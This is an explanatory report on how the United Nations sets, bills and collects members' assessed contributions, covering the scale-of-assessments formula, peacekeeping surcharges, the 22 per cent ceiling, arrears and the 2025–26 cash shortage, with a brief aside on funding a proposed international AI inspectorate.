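# UN assessed contributions, arrears and the loss of General Assembly votes

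## What UN members owe and who decides it

The United Nations has no power to tax. It bills its 193 member states for the cost of its headquarters, staff and peacekeepers. These charges are called assessed contributions, or dues. A state takes on the duty to pay when it joins and accepts the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. *United Nations Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes payment as a legal obligation.

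Most of the law is in three articles of the UN Charter. Under Article 17, the General Assembly, in which every member has a seat, approves the budget, and the organisation's expenses "shall be borne by the Members as apportioned by the General Assembly". Article 18 gives each member one vote, regardless of how much it pays, and requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for budgetary questions, which is 129 votes if all 193 take part. Under Article 19, a member loses its Assembly vote once its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two full years.

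The words "as apportioned" in Article 17 leave the division of the bill to the Assembly. Each member can argue and vote over its share, but nothing in the article lets it set the figure alone. In 1998 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published an argument that the drafters only wanted to ensure that countries, rather than special interests, financed the UN. That is hard to reconcile with the article's wording.

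### Dues and voluntary money

Dues make up the smaller part of the UN system's funding. Human Rights Watch, in a 2026 explainer, puts voluntary contributions at nearly three quarters of all UN funding, and the system's total income in 2024 at $68.3 billion. Governments choose whether to make voluntary contributions, which fund bodies such as the children's fund UNICEF and the World Food Programme. Some of these bodies also take private donations. Donors can stop giving at any time, and they increasingly earmark their money for particular activities. Members must pay their dues, which go to the whole budget that the Assembly approved, including any parts they voted against.

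Some UN offices are funded by both dues and donations. The UN human rights office gets roughly 40 per cent of its money from dues and 60 per cent from donors. The UN system also includes 15 specialised agencies, which are legally separate organisations with their own members and assessed budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that many of them use the UN's table of shares, but money owed to an agency is not owed to the UN itself.

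### Three accounts, and who pays most

UN dues go into three kinds of account. The regular budget pays for the organisation's permanent work, including political affairs, international law, human rights and the regional development commissions. It follows the calendar year and totals $3,450,426,300 for 2026, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

The peacekeeping budget is larger than the regular budget and runs from 1 July to 30 June. The 15-member Security Council, whose five permanent members hold vetoes, creates each mission and renews its mandate, and the General Assembly then has to fund it. The peacekeeping budget for 2026–27 is $5.1 billion, down from $5.4 billion the year before. It funds most of the UN's 11 peacekeeping missions, but the regular budget covers two old observer missions, one in the Middle East and one in Kashmir.

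The tribunal account is much smaller, at tens of millions of dollars a year. It now funds only one court, which is finishing the work of the war crimes tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget, China 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent. Their shares of the peacekeeping budget are 26.15, 23.78 and 6.93 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Together, the three states owe almost half of the regular budget and 57 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, and they have three of the General Assembly's 193 votes.

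These features make UN dues a useful test case for funding an AI inspectorate, a proposed international body that would check whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI development. The dues are compulsory and nearly universal, as the designers of such a body would want. But the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are assessed for 42 per cent of the regular budget and half of the peacekeeping budget. An inspectorate funded the same way would be hurt most by non-payment from the states where it had the most to inspect.

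### From a percentage to a bill

A member's bill is a percentage of a total, and different committees prepare the two numbers.

The Committee on Contributions advises the General Assembly on the scale of assessments, the table of each member's percentage share. The Assembly appoints the committee's 18 experts for three-year terms, considering geographical spread as well as experience. They meet in private for three or four weeks a year, usually in June. The Assembly resets the scale every three years and adopted the current one, for 2025 to 2027, on 24 December 2024. According to the UN Committee on Contributions' *Regular budget and working capital fund* page, the scale starts from gross national income, with relief for debt and low income per person, and each member's share must be between 0.001 and 22 per cent.

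The total starts with the budget that the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, proposes in the spring. The UN Fifth Committee's *List of documents relating to the proposed programme plan and budget* for 2027 has 36 sections on spending and three on income, plus many related reports. One committee reviews the programme plans. Another, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, reviews staffing and spending and recommends changes. Its 21 members are supposed to be independent experts, but diplomats told Human Rights Watch that the Chinese and Russian members in effect follow their governments, especially on human rights posts.

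The main negotiations take place in the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's committee for budgets and administration, where all 193 members have a seat. Its negotiations on the 2026 budget ran from 6 October to 30 December 2025 and were harder than usual because the Secretary-General had replaced the spring proposal with a much smaller one in September. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* reports the UN Controller's complaint that his staff had prepared the budget in under six weeks and then answered more than 2,000 questions from the Advisory Committee.

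The Fifth Committee customarily works by consensus, so the two-thirds rule rarely comes into play. It did on the last day, when Russia, speaking for a group of countries, proposed denying money to several human rights mandates, including the inquiry on Ukraine. The committee rejected the proposal by 85 votes to 14, with 48 abstentions. Russia tried again in the full Assembly that afternoon and lost by 84 to 14. Cuba lost a separate amendment by 80 to 20. The Assembly then adopted all the committee's texts without a vote, according to the United Nations account of the meeting, and the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Programme budget for 2026* (2025) notes the same.

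Consensus gives a determined minority more influence than its votes would, at least when the other members prefer compromise to a vote. The committee closed an earlier session in spring 2025 with few results after five weeks of talks. The British delegate complained that a single delegation had blocked agreement on some issues, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concludes Resumed Session amidst Concerns Over Working Methods, Meagre Results*. The December votes showed the limit of that influence, since fourteen states could force a vote but could not stop the budget.

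Once the Assembly has a budget, it still has to work out how much of it to bill. The UN General Assembly's *Programme budget for 2025* (2024) sets out the arithmetic for that year:

| Step | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Budget for 2025 | 3,717,379,600 |
| Plus late additions to the 2024 budget | 25,972,800 |
| Minus general income, such as sales and services | 34,801,100 |
| Minus credits from the 2023 budget | 88,824,100 |
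| Minus costs recovered from the UN mission in Libya | 5,200,000 |
| Plus spending authorised outside the budget | 139,500,000 |
| Total to bill to members | 3,754,027,200 |

The credits are budgeted money that the UN did not spend in 2023. Under its financial rules, the UN returns this money to members by lowering a later bill. The $139.5 million near the bottom is commitment authority, the UN's term for permission to spend up to a limit on something the Assembly has not yet formally budgeted for. Most of it was for political missions, and the rest was for the coordinators who lead UN work in individual countries. In 2025 these additions exceeded the deductions, so members owed slightly more than the headline budget.

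The Assembly then applies the scale. It divides nearly all of the total by the regular percentages, but uses the peacekeeping percentages for $25 million, which is half of a grant for peacebuilding. On these figures, a state at the 0.001 per cent floor owed less than $38,000 for 2025, and the United States owed more than $800 million. Finally, the UN reduces the bill using the proceeds of a levy that it deducts from its employees' pay in place of national income tax. It credits these proceeds, about $331 million that year, to members in a tax equalisation fund.

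After the vote, the Secretary-General writes to each member with the amount it owes. Under the UN's Financial Regulations, the full amount is due within 30 days of the letter's arrival or on 1 January of the budget year, whichever is later. If the Assembly adopts the budget in the last days of December, payment is therefore due around early February. Any amount still unpaid on the following 1 January counts as one year in arrears. The UN bills members for peacekeeping separately, on that budget's own calendar.

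### How far the 2026 budget fell

Published accounts disagree about how large a cut the $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026 represents. *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025), a UN News story carried by Global Issues, puts it at about 7 per cent. Human Rights Watch gives 15 per cent, and others give 9.2 per cent.

The best figure for the cut in the UN's budget from 2025 to 2026 is 9.6 per cent. The 2026 budget is $364.4 million below the 2025 budget of $3,814.8 million, which includes the additions that the General Assembly made after its first vote. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, uses the same baseline in the *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) and cites a financial regulation for doing so.

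The 7 per cent figure is based on the December 2024 budget, before additions of about $97 million, almost all for the UN's political mission in Iraq. Little of this was new money, because the $95.4 million that the Fifth Committee approved for Iraq in spring 2025 replaced $86.5 million of the commitment authority in the table above, which the Assembly had already added to members' bills. The December figure therefore understates what the UN could spend in 2025, and a comparison with it understates the cut. The cut comes to 9.2 per cent instead of 9.6 when the two budgets are rounded to $3.45 billion and $3.8 billion.

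The Secretary-General requested the 15 per cent cut. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) asked for $3,238.2 million, 15.1 per cent below the same $3,814.8 million. The Assembly approved about $212 million more than he requested. Some of the difference is probably recosting, the UN's adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, which the request left out. The UN's press release blurred the difference by saying that the approved budget "largely reflects" the 15 per cent reduction, which may be why the figure remained in use after the negotiation.

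The Secretary-General has again asked for a smaller budget for 2027. Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026) reports a proposal of $3.3 billion, which it describes as $40.8 million, or 1.2 per cent, below the approved level for 2026. These figures do not quite match, since subtracting $40.8 million from the $3,450.4 million approved for 2026 leaves about $3.41 billion. Either the $3.3 billion is loosely rounded or the comparison uses a lower figure for 2026.

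## How each country's share is calculated

A fixed series of calculations on national statistics determines each member's percentage of the UN regular budget. The General Assembly chooses the rules, the UN Statistics Division collects the data, and the Committee on Contributions reviews the result before the Assembly adopts it. *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (United Nations, 2024), the resolution on the current scale, lists eight elements of the method, from the measure of income to the highest permitted share. The Assembly has kept the same method since the scale for 2001 to 2003, so changes in a country's percentage now almost always come from new data.

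### National income and debt

The calculation starts with gross national income, the total income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad. Governments report it in their own currencies. The Statistics Division converts it to US dollars, usually at the average market exchange rate for the year, and then averages the yearly figures over a base period.

The 2025–2027 scale has two base periods, 2020 to 2022 and 2017 to 2022. The Division runs the whole calculation once for each and averages the two results to get the final percentage. This arrangement dates from 2000 and was a compromise between members who wanted a short base period and those who wanted a long one, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024).

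A country's first share is its average national income divided by the total for all 193 members. The mean of this share over the two runs is 24.976 per cent for the United States, 18.448 per cent for China and zero, after rounding, for Tuvalu, a Pacific island state.

As debt relief, the Division then deducts part of a country's external debt from its national income if the country is below the World Bank's line for high-income economies. For each year of the base period, it deducts 12.5 per cent of the country's total external debt, on the assumption that countries repay an eighth of the principal each year. It does not deduct interest, because national income already accounts for it.

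The deductions take about 1.2 per cent off the members' combined income, and the Division then recalculates every share on the smaller total. This slightly raises the shares of countries without a deduction. The US share, for example, rises from 24.976 to 25.283 per cent. The step benefits 121 countries, but it moves only 0.766 percentage points between members.

### Relief for low income per person

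The low-income adjustment moves about ten times as much, 7.897 percentage points. It exists because a large, poor country can have a big national income and still have little to spare for each inhabitant. The threshold is the average income per person across the whole UN membership, which was $11,897 in the three-year base period and $11,473 in the six-year one. For a country below the threshold, the formula is:

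new share = old share × (1 − 0.8 × (threshold − income per person) ÷ threshold)

Income per person here means income after the debt deduction. In the United Nations report's example, the threshold is $5,000 and a country's income per person is $1,000. The country is 80 per cent below the threshold, so its share falls by 80 per cent multiplied by 0.8, or 64 per cent. A country 10 per cent below the threshold would lose 8 per cent of its share, and no country can lose more than 80 per cent.

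The UN's worked example for the six-year base period uses real data for Bangladesh, which starts with 0.445 per cent of members' total income. The debt deduction lowers this share to 0.440 per cent, and the low-income adjustment then cuts it to 0.160 per cent, a reduction of about 64 per cent. A cut of that size implies that Bangladesh's income per person was about $2,350, just under 80 per cent below the threshold.

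The shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so the countries above the threshold, except the United States, pay for this relief in proportion to their shares. The United States will end at the 22 per cent ceiling whatever happens at this stage. If the Division assigned it part of the cost, the ceiling would later shift that part to the other countries, including the poor ones that the adjustment is meant to help.

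When the United States carries none of the low-income relief, the relief falls on countries with about 38 per cent of the debt-adjusted income instead of 63 per cent. On the six-year base, this raises their shares by nearly 23 per cent. The report's figure of 13.6 per cent for countries above the threshold is based on the United States carrying its part. Australia, which is above the threshold, has 1.609 per cent of the members' income in the six-year example but is assessed at 2.088 per cent. Most of the rise comes from other countries' low-income relief, and most of the remainder comes from the US ceiling.

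### The floor and the two ceilings

Three limits follow. The floor lifts any share below 0.001 per cent up to that level, which affected 14 states in the 2024 calculation.

A separate ceiling then limits the least developed countries, a UN category of 45 poor states, to 0.01 per cent each. It helps only eight of them, because the rest are already at or below that level. Bangladesh benefits by far the most. In the six-year example, the ceiling cuts its share by 94 per cent, from 0.160 per cent after the income formula to 0.010 per cent. If Bangladesh left the category, its assessment would be roughly 17 times as high.

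The last step is the general ceiling of 22 per cent, which affects only the United States. On the six-year base, the US share after the debt adjustment is 25.118 per cent, so the ceiling moves 3.118 percentage points onto other members. The average across the two base periods is 3.283 points, worth about $122 million on the part of the 2025 bill that followed the regular scale.

That figure understates what the ceiling saves the United States, because the ceiling is also the only reason to excuse it from paying for low-income relief. Applying the 13.6 per cent increase to 25.118 per cent gives about 28.5 per cent, so on the six-year base the ceiling saves it closer to 6.5 percentage points, or over $240 million on the 2025 bill.

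The Committee's step-by-step figures for a few members, as means of the two runs, are below. All are percentages.

| Member | Share of income | After debt relief | After low-income relief | After floor and poorest-state ceiling | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.614 | 6.930 |
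| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
| Australia | 1.621 | 1.641 | 1.940 | 1.946 | 2.040 |
| Chile | 0.297 | 0.300 | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.374 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Tuvalu | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Japan, Australia and Chile all pay about 26 per cent more than their share of the members' combined income. China pays 8 per cent more and the United States 12 per cent less. India pays about a third of its share. "Capacity to pay" fairly describes how the method treats most countries relative to one another, but not how it treats the United States, the largest payer, whose rate has stayed at 22 per cent since 2001 while its share of world income has gone up and down.

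### Peacekeeping: discounts for most, a surcharge for five

The UN divides peacekeeping costs on a steeper scale than its regular budget. The General Assembly set out principles for sharing these costs in 1963. In 1973 it put members into four groups to pay for a force in the Middle East, according to a United Nations report on the scale. In 2000 it replaced the groups with ten levels, labelled A to J. A member's peacekeeping rate is its regular rate, adjusted by a proportion set for its level.

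The rates in the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) give these proportions for 2025:

| Level | Members | Peacekeeping rate as a percentage of regular rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permanent members of the Security Council | 118.9 |
| B | Most other rich states, including Japan and Germany | 100 |
| C | Brunei, Kuwait, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | 92.5 |
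| D | None at present | – |
| E | Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Saint Kitts and Nevis | 60 |
| F | Hungary, Oman, Uruguay and five others | 40 |
| G | Chile, Croatia, Panama, Poland | 30 |
| H | Costa Rica and Seychelles | 20 |
| I | Most developing countries, including Brazil and India | 20 |
| J | Least developed countries | 10 |

Some members do not pay the standard rate for a level. Bulgaria and Romania moved to level H voluntarily and pay 30 per cent of their regular rates instead of 20. Czechia and Estonia are moving up to level B. The Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia belong to level B but have a 7.5 per cent discount for 2025 to 2027 only. The discount rests on an understanding that the chair of the Fifth Committee and the President of the Assembly read out when the Assembly adopted the rates.

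As a level G member, Chile has a peacekeeping rate of 0.1122 per cent, which is 30 per cent of its regular budget rate of 0.374 per cent. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, it pays about $5.7 million, compared with $19 million at its regular rate.

The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge that covers other countries' discounts. In 2025 those discounts total 9.819 percentage points. The five share this amount in proportion to their regular rates, which raises their combined share from 51.947 to 61.766 per cent. Each therefore pays 1.189 times its regular rate. The United States' rate rises from 22 to 26.1584 per cent, and China's from 20.004 to 23.7851 per cent. The five also cover the special discount for Saudi Arabia and the other two countries.

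The usual justification for the peacekeeping surcharge on the Security Council's five permanent members is that they have a special responsibility for peace and security. Each can also veto any mission it doesn't want to pay for. This veto power is a stronger argument for the surcharge than income, since Russia pays it despite having a far lower income per person than Germany, which does not.

The often quoted US peacekeeping rate of 26.15 per cent is the 2025 figure truncated to two decimal places. The rate falls to 26.1371 per cent in 2026 and 26.1176 per cent in 2027 because Czechia and Estonia lose their discounts in stages, which leaves the five permanent Security Council members slightly less to cover. All three rates exceed the 25 per cent cap that the US Congress enacted in 1994. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) describes that cap as the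 source of growing US peacekeeping arrears.

The surcharge pays mainly for discounts to Level I countries, which account for more than three quarters of all discounts. The least developed countries receive a 90 per cent discount, which a United Nations assessment document describes as the highest available, but they account for less than 2 per cent of the total because their regular rates are already tiny. In Level I, Brazil's rate alone falls from 1.411 to 0.2822 per cent, a saving of 1.13 percentage points, which is more than six times the combined saving of all 45 least developed countries.

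The UN applies these rates to each mission separately. Its *Prior Peacekeeping Assessment Year* page has an entry for each one, including the observer force on the Golan Heights and the mission in South Sudan. The UN also splits each mission's year into periods. The Golan Heights assessments for 2025–26 cover July to December and January to June, while the first South Sudan assessment runs from 1 July to 30 April and the next starts on 1 May. These breaks match the dates when the Security Council has to renew the two mandates.

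A member's peacekeeping debt is therefore a collection of separate debts. A government that objects to one mission can identify its exact share of that mission's cost, refuse to pay it and pay for the rest. Regular budget contributions are not divided this way, but a government can still estimate its share of an activity's cost and deduct it.

### How the ceiling came down

The method has always included a ceiling, which has fallen over time. The first scale, for 1946 and 1947, set it at 39.89 per cent. It fell in small steps through the early 1950s to 33.33 per cent in 1954, and was 31.52 per cent by the 1971–1973 scale. The Assembly then cut it to 25 per cent from 1974, and to 22 per cent from 2001 as part of a bargain with the United States at the end of 2000.

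From 1956 to 1976, the Assembly also limited contributions per head of population, so that no country could pay more per person than the member with the highest assessment. The Assembly decided in 1974 to abolish that rule, on the Committee's recommendation.

Relief for poorer countries expanded over the same decades. The floor fell from 0.04 per cent in 1946 to 0.001 per cent in 1998. In 1948 the low-income formula took off 40 per cent of the gap between a country's income per person and a fixed threshold of $1,000. The percentage rose to 85 in 1983 and settled at 80 in 1998. Until 1979 all members shared the cost of this relief, so a country slightly below the threshold could pay more than it received. Since then only countries above the threshold have paid for it.

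Together, the lower ceiling and more generous relief shifted costs onto rich countries other than the richest, mainly states such as Japan, Germany and Australia. The Committee's arguments about fairness are therefore rarely a simple contest between rich and poor, because several of its members come from wealthier countries that have reason to object to both changes.

The ceiling hasn't changed since 2001, but its effect has varied a great deal. It shifted 8.467 percentage points in the scale for 2007 to 2009, when the earlier base years gave the United States a larger share of the members' income. By 2016 to 2018 the shift had shrunk to 0.762 points, and the ceiling had almost no effect on the final stage of the calculation. The shift has grown in every scale since, to 3.283 points.

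In 2024 a delegate defended the 22 per cent ceiling as part of the method since 1945, according to a United Nations account of the Fifth Committee's debate. The idea of a ceiling dates from then, but the 22 per cent figure is more recent. In the same debate, China's delegate argued that the scale should fully reflect capacity to pay, and blamed the UN's cash shortage mainly on one major contributor. A year later the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating bloc of developing countries, complained that the largest debtor was the only country to benefit from the ceiling and that it kept its privileges in the Security Council, according to the UN meeting record.

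The complaint that the ceiling is unfair is arithmetically correct, but there is also a practical case for having one. An organisation that gets 28.5 per cent of its budget from one government loses more when that government stops paying than one that gets 22 per cent. Raising the ceiling would bring the scale closer to each country's ability to pay, but it would make the UN's income less secure unless the United States also became a more reliable payer.

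### Old data

The 2025–2027 scale uses figures for 2017 to 2022. In 2027, the newest figures will be five years old and the oldest will be ten. A country that suffers a war or a financial collapse in 2025 will still owe a share based on its earlier income until the end of 2027.

Even the 2022 figures are incomplete. By June 2024, only 104 members had sent their national accounts for that year, and the Statistics Division had to estimate income for 36. For most of those 36, it could start from official figures for gross domestic product. Countries often revise their first estimates heavily, so the Committee must choose between recent figures and older ones that are more reliable.

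Committee members who favour a short base period want the scale to reflect what countries can pay now, especially after conflicts, natural disasters or pandemics. Supporters of a longer one want to smooth out sharp swings from year to year. The statisticians told the Committee that the base period affects the outcome more than any other element, and that no length is technically better than another. The choice is therefore mostly about who pays. A long base period helps fast-growing economies, because it counts more of the years when they were poorer, and it hurts those in decline.

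Some members would like to recalculate the scale every year. The rules would still be fixed for three years, but each January the newest year of data would replace the oldest. This would bring assessments closer to current income and spread out the large changes that countries now see every three years. Opponents say it would make national budgeting harder and require the Assembly to approve the scale annually. Peacekeeping assessments would also be limited to six months at a time, which could disrupt the missions' cash flow. Other international organisations, including some arms inspectorates, use versions of the UN scale and would have to adapt.

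The opponents of annual recalculation probably have the better case while the UN is short of money. Recalculating every year would improve accuracy, but it would also cause a yearly fight over percentages in an Assembly that already struggles to finish its budget before New Year.

An older disagreement concerns what to measure. In 1995 a working group of governments concluded that gross national disposable income was in theory the best guide to capacity to pay. It includes transfers such as the money migrants send home, which can be a large part of a poor country's resources. The working group thought the data too unreliable, and the problem remains. By June 2024 only 65 members, accounting for 39.2 per cent of contributions, had supplied the figure for 2022.

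### Exchange rates and borders

A country's income in dollars depends on the exchange rate, and the official rate can be badly misleading if the country has several exchange rates or very high inflation. The United Nations report describes how the Committee screens for such cases. The Committee looks for countries where the growth factor of dollar income per person was above 1.5 times or below 0.67 times the world's. It also checks whether a currency's valuation index, which compares price changes at home and in the United States, is within 20 per cent of the average for all members.

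In 2024 the test identified Angola, Iran, Lebanon, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela and Yemen. For Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela, the Committee replaced the market exchange rate with one that moves with the difference between local and US inflation. Venezuela's share of the regular budget fell from 0.175 to 0.069 per cent and Lebanon's from 0.036 to 0.022 per cent.

Iran sent its deputy foreign minister to ask the Committee to use the UN's operational rate, the exchange rate the organisation uses for its own transactions in the country. This would have given Iran a lower income in dollars. One Committee member supported the request, but the rest preferred the inflation-based rate, and Iran's assessment rose slightly, from 0.371 to 0.386 per cent. Libya also appealed, but the Committee kept the market rate, and Libya's assessment more than doubled, from 0.018 to 0.040 per cent.

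Market exchange rates are published and treat countries alike, whereas each exception requires a judgement in which governments have an interest. But an official rate is hard to defend when hardly anyone can buy dollars at it. The Committee screens countries by formula and then decides case by case, which seems reasonable. The stakes for other countries are low, because the three countries with special rates together owe less than half of one per cent of the regular budget.

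Borders are a more political problem, though the sums are again small. In 2024 one member of the Committee, whom its report does not name, proposed counting Mayotte's data under the Comoros instead of France, the Chagos Archipelago's under Mauritius and Kosovo's under Serbia, to match his reading of UN resolutions. He also wanted the Committee to use Russia's latest census. Another member objected that the census included the population of Crimea, contrary to the Assembly's position on Ukraine's territory. No one else supported the proposal. The proposer asked for a vote, but too few members were present to hold one, and he dissociated himself from the results.

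### China and the low-income threshold

For years, richer members complained mainly that China, the world's second-largest economy, still received relief for low income. It did under the 2022–2024 scale, when it had 16.687 per cent of members' income but paid 15.254 per cent of the regular budget.

In the 2025–2027 scale, China's income per person is above the low-income threshold on the three-year base, so it helps pay for other countries' relief, and just below the threshold on the six-year base, so it still gets some relief itself. Together, these effects raise China's share by about 5 per cent. China's share of world income grew by 10.6 per cent from the 2022–2024 scale, but its assessed share grew by 31.1 per cent. This increase in its assessed share added about $177 million to its 2025 bill.

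Crossing the threshold can also reduce a country's assessment sharply. When Argentina fell below it on the six-year base, its assessment fell by 31.8 per cent, although its income share had fallen by only 16.2 per cent. These jumps are a defect of the formula. A country just below the threshold gets almost no relief and pays nothing towards other countries' relief, while a country just above it pays the full surcharge. On the six-year base, a small rise in income could therefore increase a country's assessment by more than a fifth.

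The Committee has looked at two ways to reduce the jump. All members could share the cost of the relief, as they did before 1979, or the Division could subtract relief from poor countries' income and recalculate everyone's share, as it does for debt. Some members see no need for either, arguing that most large changes reflect real growth and that averaging two base periods already reduces them. China's case supports the second point, because the six-year base delayed part of its increase.

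Some members of the Committee want to set the threshold at one of the World Bank's income lines instead of the world average. They argue that relief for low income should go to countries with low incomes. By their count, 106 of the 133 countries that benefit are middle-income by the World Bank's definition, and 51 upper-middle-income countries get 32.4 per cent of the relief. On the six-year base, a threshold at the low-income line of $1,053 would reduce the relief from 8.537 percentage points to 0.131, and one at the lower-middle-income line of $4,125 would reduce it to 2.965.

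Defenders reply that the world average reflects economic reality and that the system is correcting itself as countries grow. Total low-income relief fell from 9.433 to 7.897 points between the last two scales. Defenders also suspect the proposals are mainly a way for richer states to pay less.

The critics' figures are a weaker argument against the adjustment than they seem. If upper-middle-income countries get about a third of the relief, two thirds goes to poorer ones. India alone gets around a quarter of the total, and it has more poor people than most of the countries the critics want to protect. A threshold at the low-income line would in effect abolish the adjustment. But the critics have a point about how the threshold moves. As poor countries become richer, they raise the world average, and the threshold with it, so they keep qualifying for longer. A threshold that rose only with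 inflation would avoid this, and the Committee has agreed that it is a possible alternative.

The Assembly introduced the debt adjustment in 1986 for countries in a debt crisis. Some Committee members complain that most of the relief now goes to upper-middle-income countries, including some that lend large sums abroad. The report doesn't name China, but the description fits it well. These members would prefer to count only public debt, or to use actual repayments instead of assuming that countries repay an eighth of their total debt. Others answer that private debt also burdens a country's economy, and that a rule based on repayments would give the least relief to countries too poor to repay.

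The sums involved hardly justify the attention given to the debt deduction. Removing China's deduction would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to its share before the later adjustments. Correcting the repayment period to the 9.5 years or so that countries actually take would matter even less, because it would only reduce the yearly deduction from 12.5 to about 10.5 per cent of their debt.

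Richer members have also tried a more direct approach. Since 2022 the Committee has discussed a "safeguard measure", which would stop any country's assessment from rising too far above its share of world income. The Statistics Division tested limits of 20 and 30 per cent, and likened the measure to the ceiling for the least developed countries. Supporters say it would reinforce the principle of capacity to pay. Opponents say it would take back relief that the Assembly meant to give, and responded by proposing a limit that would protect the Group of 77 and China.

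Opponents are right that most of the cost would have to fall on China and on middle-income states such as India and Brazil. Countries such as Japan and Australia pay about 26 per cent more than their income share, so limiting that excess to 20 per cent would cut their bills. The United States could not make up the difference because it is at its ceiling, and the least developed countries have a ceiling too.

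Every proposal is hard to agree on because the percentages must add up to 100, so some countries' shares would rise, and the Statistics Division can calculate in advance which ones. The Assembly has acknowledged since at least 2021 that the method could be better but hasn't agreed on how. In June 2025 the Committee again left each element unchanged and decided to consider "the scope of any reform", according to the United Nations' *Sessions* page. The Assembly wants the Committee's recommendations by late 2027, when it has to adopt the scale for 2028 to 2030. If China's income per person is above the average in both base periods by then, China will lose the rest of its low-income relief even if the rules don't change.

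## How late payment becomes a cash crisis

A UN budget is permission to spend, but the cash arrives only as members pay their dues. The organisation has to pay its staff every month from January, but many governments pay in the summer or autumn, and a few do not pay at all. The UN can therefore run out of money even in a year when it spends well under its budget.

The UN's 2026 regular budget is about $288 million a month. By 30 April the UN had collected $1.67 billion of the $3.3 billion it had billed for the year, according to UN Press' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). The amount collected would cover just under six months of budgeted spending. In May, Catherine Pollard, the UN's top management official, told the Fifth Committee that the UN had enough cash to meet legal obligations, such as salaries, contracts and leases, only until mid-August.

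The UN also has to guess when the rest will come. Managers cannot safely hire someone in March if the money for the salary may not arrive until November. China paid its 2025 dues on 29 October, which left two months to spend money meant for the whole year. Late payment can cause underspending even when every dollar eventually arrives, so Pollard asked governments to at least tell the UN when they planned to pay.

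### Where the UN finds cash

Most governments would borrow to cover a gap like this, but the UN does not borrow commercially to make up for late dues. It relies first on the Working Capital Fund, a reserve that covers spending until income arrives. If that is too small, the General Assembly's terms for 2025 let the Secretary-General use cash from special funds in his custody or loans that the Assembly has authorised, but he cannot take out a bank loan on his own authority.

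The UN drew on its reserves in order in autumn 2025. Jose Navarro, a financial controller, gives the amounts in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus. To cover the September payroll, the UN borrowed $250 million from the Working Capital Fund, which emptied it. It then took $226.9 million from the Special Account, a separate reserve, and $130 million from closed war crimes tribunals. Pollard had described the tribunals' surplus cash as the last buffer the Assembly had approved, according to the United Nations. The three sums total $607 million, slightly less than two months of the 2025 budget, but the UN still nearly ran out of cash in December.

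When members pay late, the UN can lend money from one of its accounts to another. It has to repay these loans from later dues, so they can cover a delay but cannot replace dues that are never paid.

With reserves this small, the UN starts holding back spending long before they run out. By May 2025 it had frozen hiring and scaled back some services, according to UN Geneva's *UN faces deepening financial crisis, urges members to pay up* (2025). Singapore's delegate told the Fifth Committee that by October the UN was operating at 83 per cent of its approved budget, the United Nations reported. It began 2026 with restrictions in place and planned to keep them until it was sure it could meet its legal obligations to the end of December. Because it must pay salaries and honour signed contracts, it has to save by postponing what it can, such as filling vacant posts.

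When peacekeeping cash runs short, the UN can pool money across active missions and draw on a Peacekeeping Reserve Fund. It can also delay payments to the countries that supply the missions, which it reimburses for their soldiers and police separately from their equipment. In May 2026, reimbursements for personnel in active missions were up to date, but those for equipment were three quarters behind, according to UN Press' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026).

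The equipment debt came to roughly $483 million. The Group of 77 complained that the delay forces troop-contributing states, many of them poor, to finance peacekeeping themselves. The complaint is fair, because the UN is in effect borrowing from governments that never agreed to lend.

### Late payers and non-payers

In 2024 the UN collected regular-budget payments equal to 102.9 per cent of that year's bill. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because members also pay off older debts. In 2025 it fell to 76.7 per cent, the lowest in seven years, and year-end arrears doubled to a record $1.57 billion. In May 2026 the UN expected to collect 91.1 per cent of that year's bill.

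| Date | Unpaid regular-budget dues |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $760 million |
| May 2025 | $2.4 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $1.87 billion |
| End of 2025 | $1.57 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | $1.46 billion |

The unpaid total jumps when the UN sends out its bills at the start of the year and falls as members pay, so a spring figure is comparable only with another spring figure. The spring total rose by $400 million between 2025 and 2026, while the autumn total fell by about the same amount.

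The autumn 2026 figure comes from India's statement to the Fifth Committee on 19 October, reported in The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). It is 22 per cent lower than the previous autumn's, a drop that India's delegate, Surendra Adhana, called "marginal". He was right not to make much of it, because without the $725 million that the United States paid towards the regular budget in September, the total would have been about $2.2 billion, higher than a year earlier.

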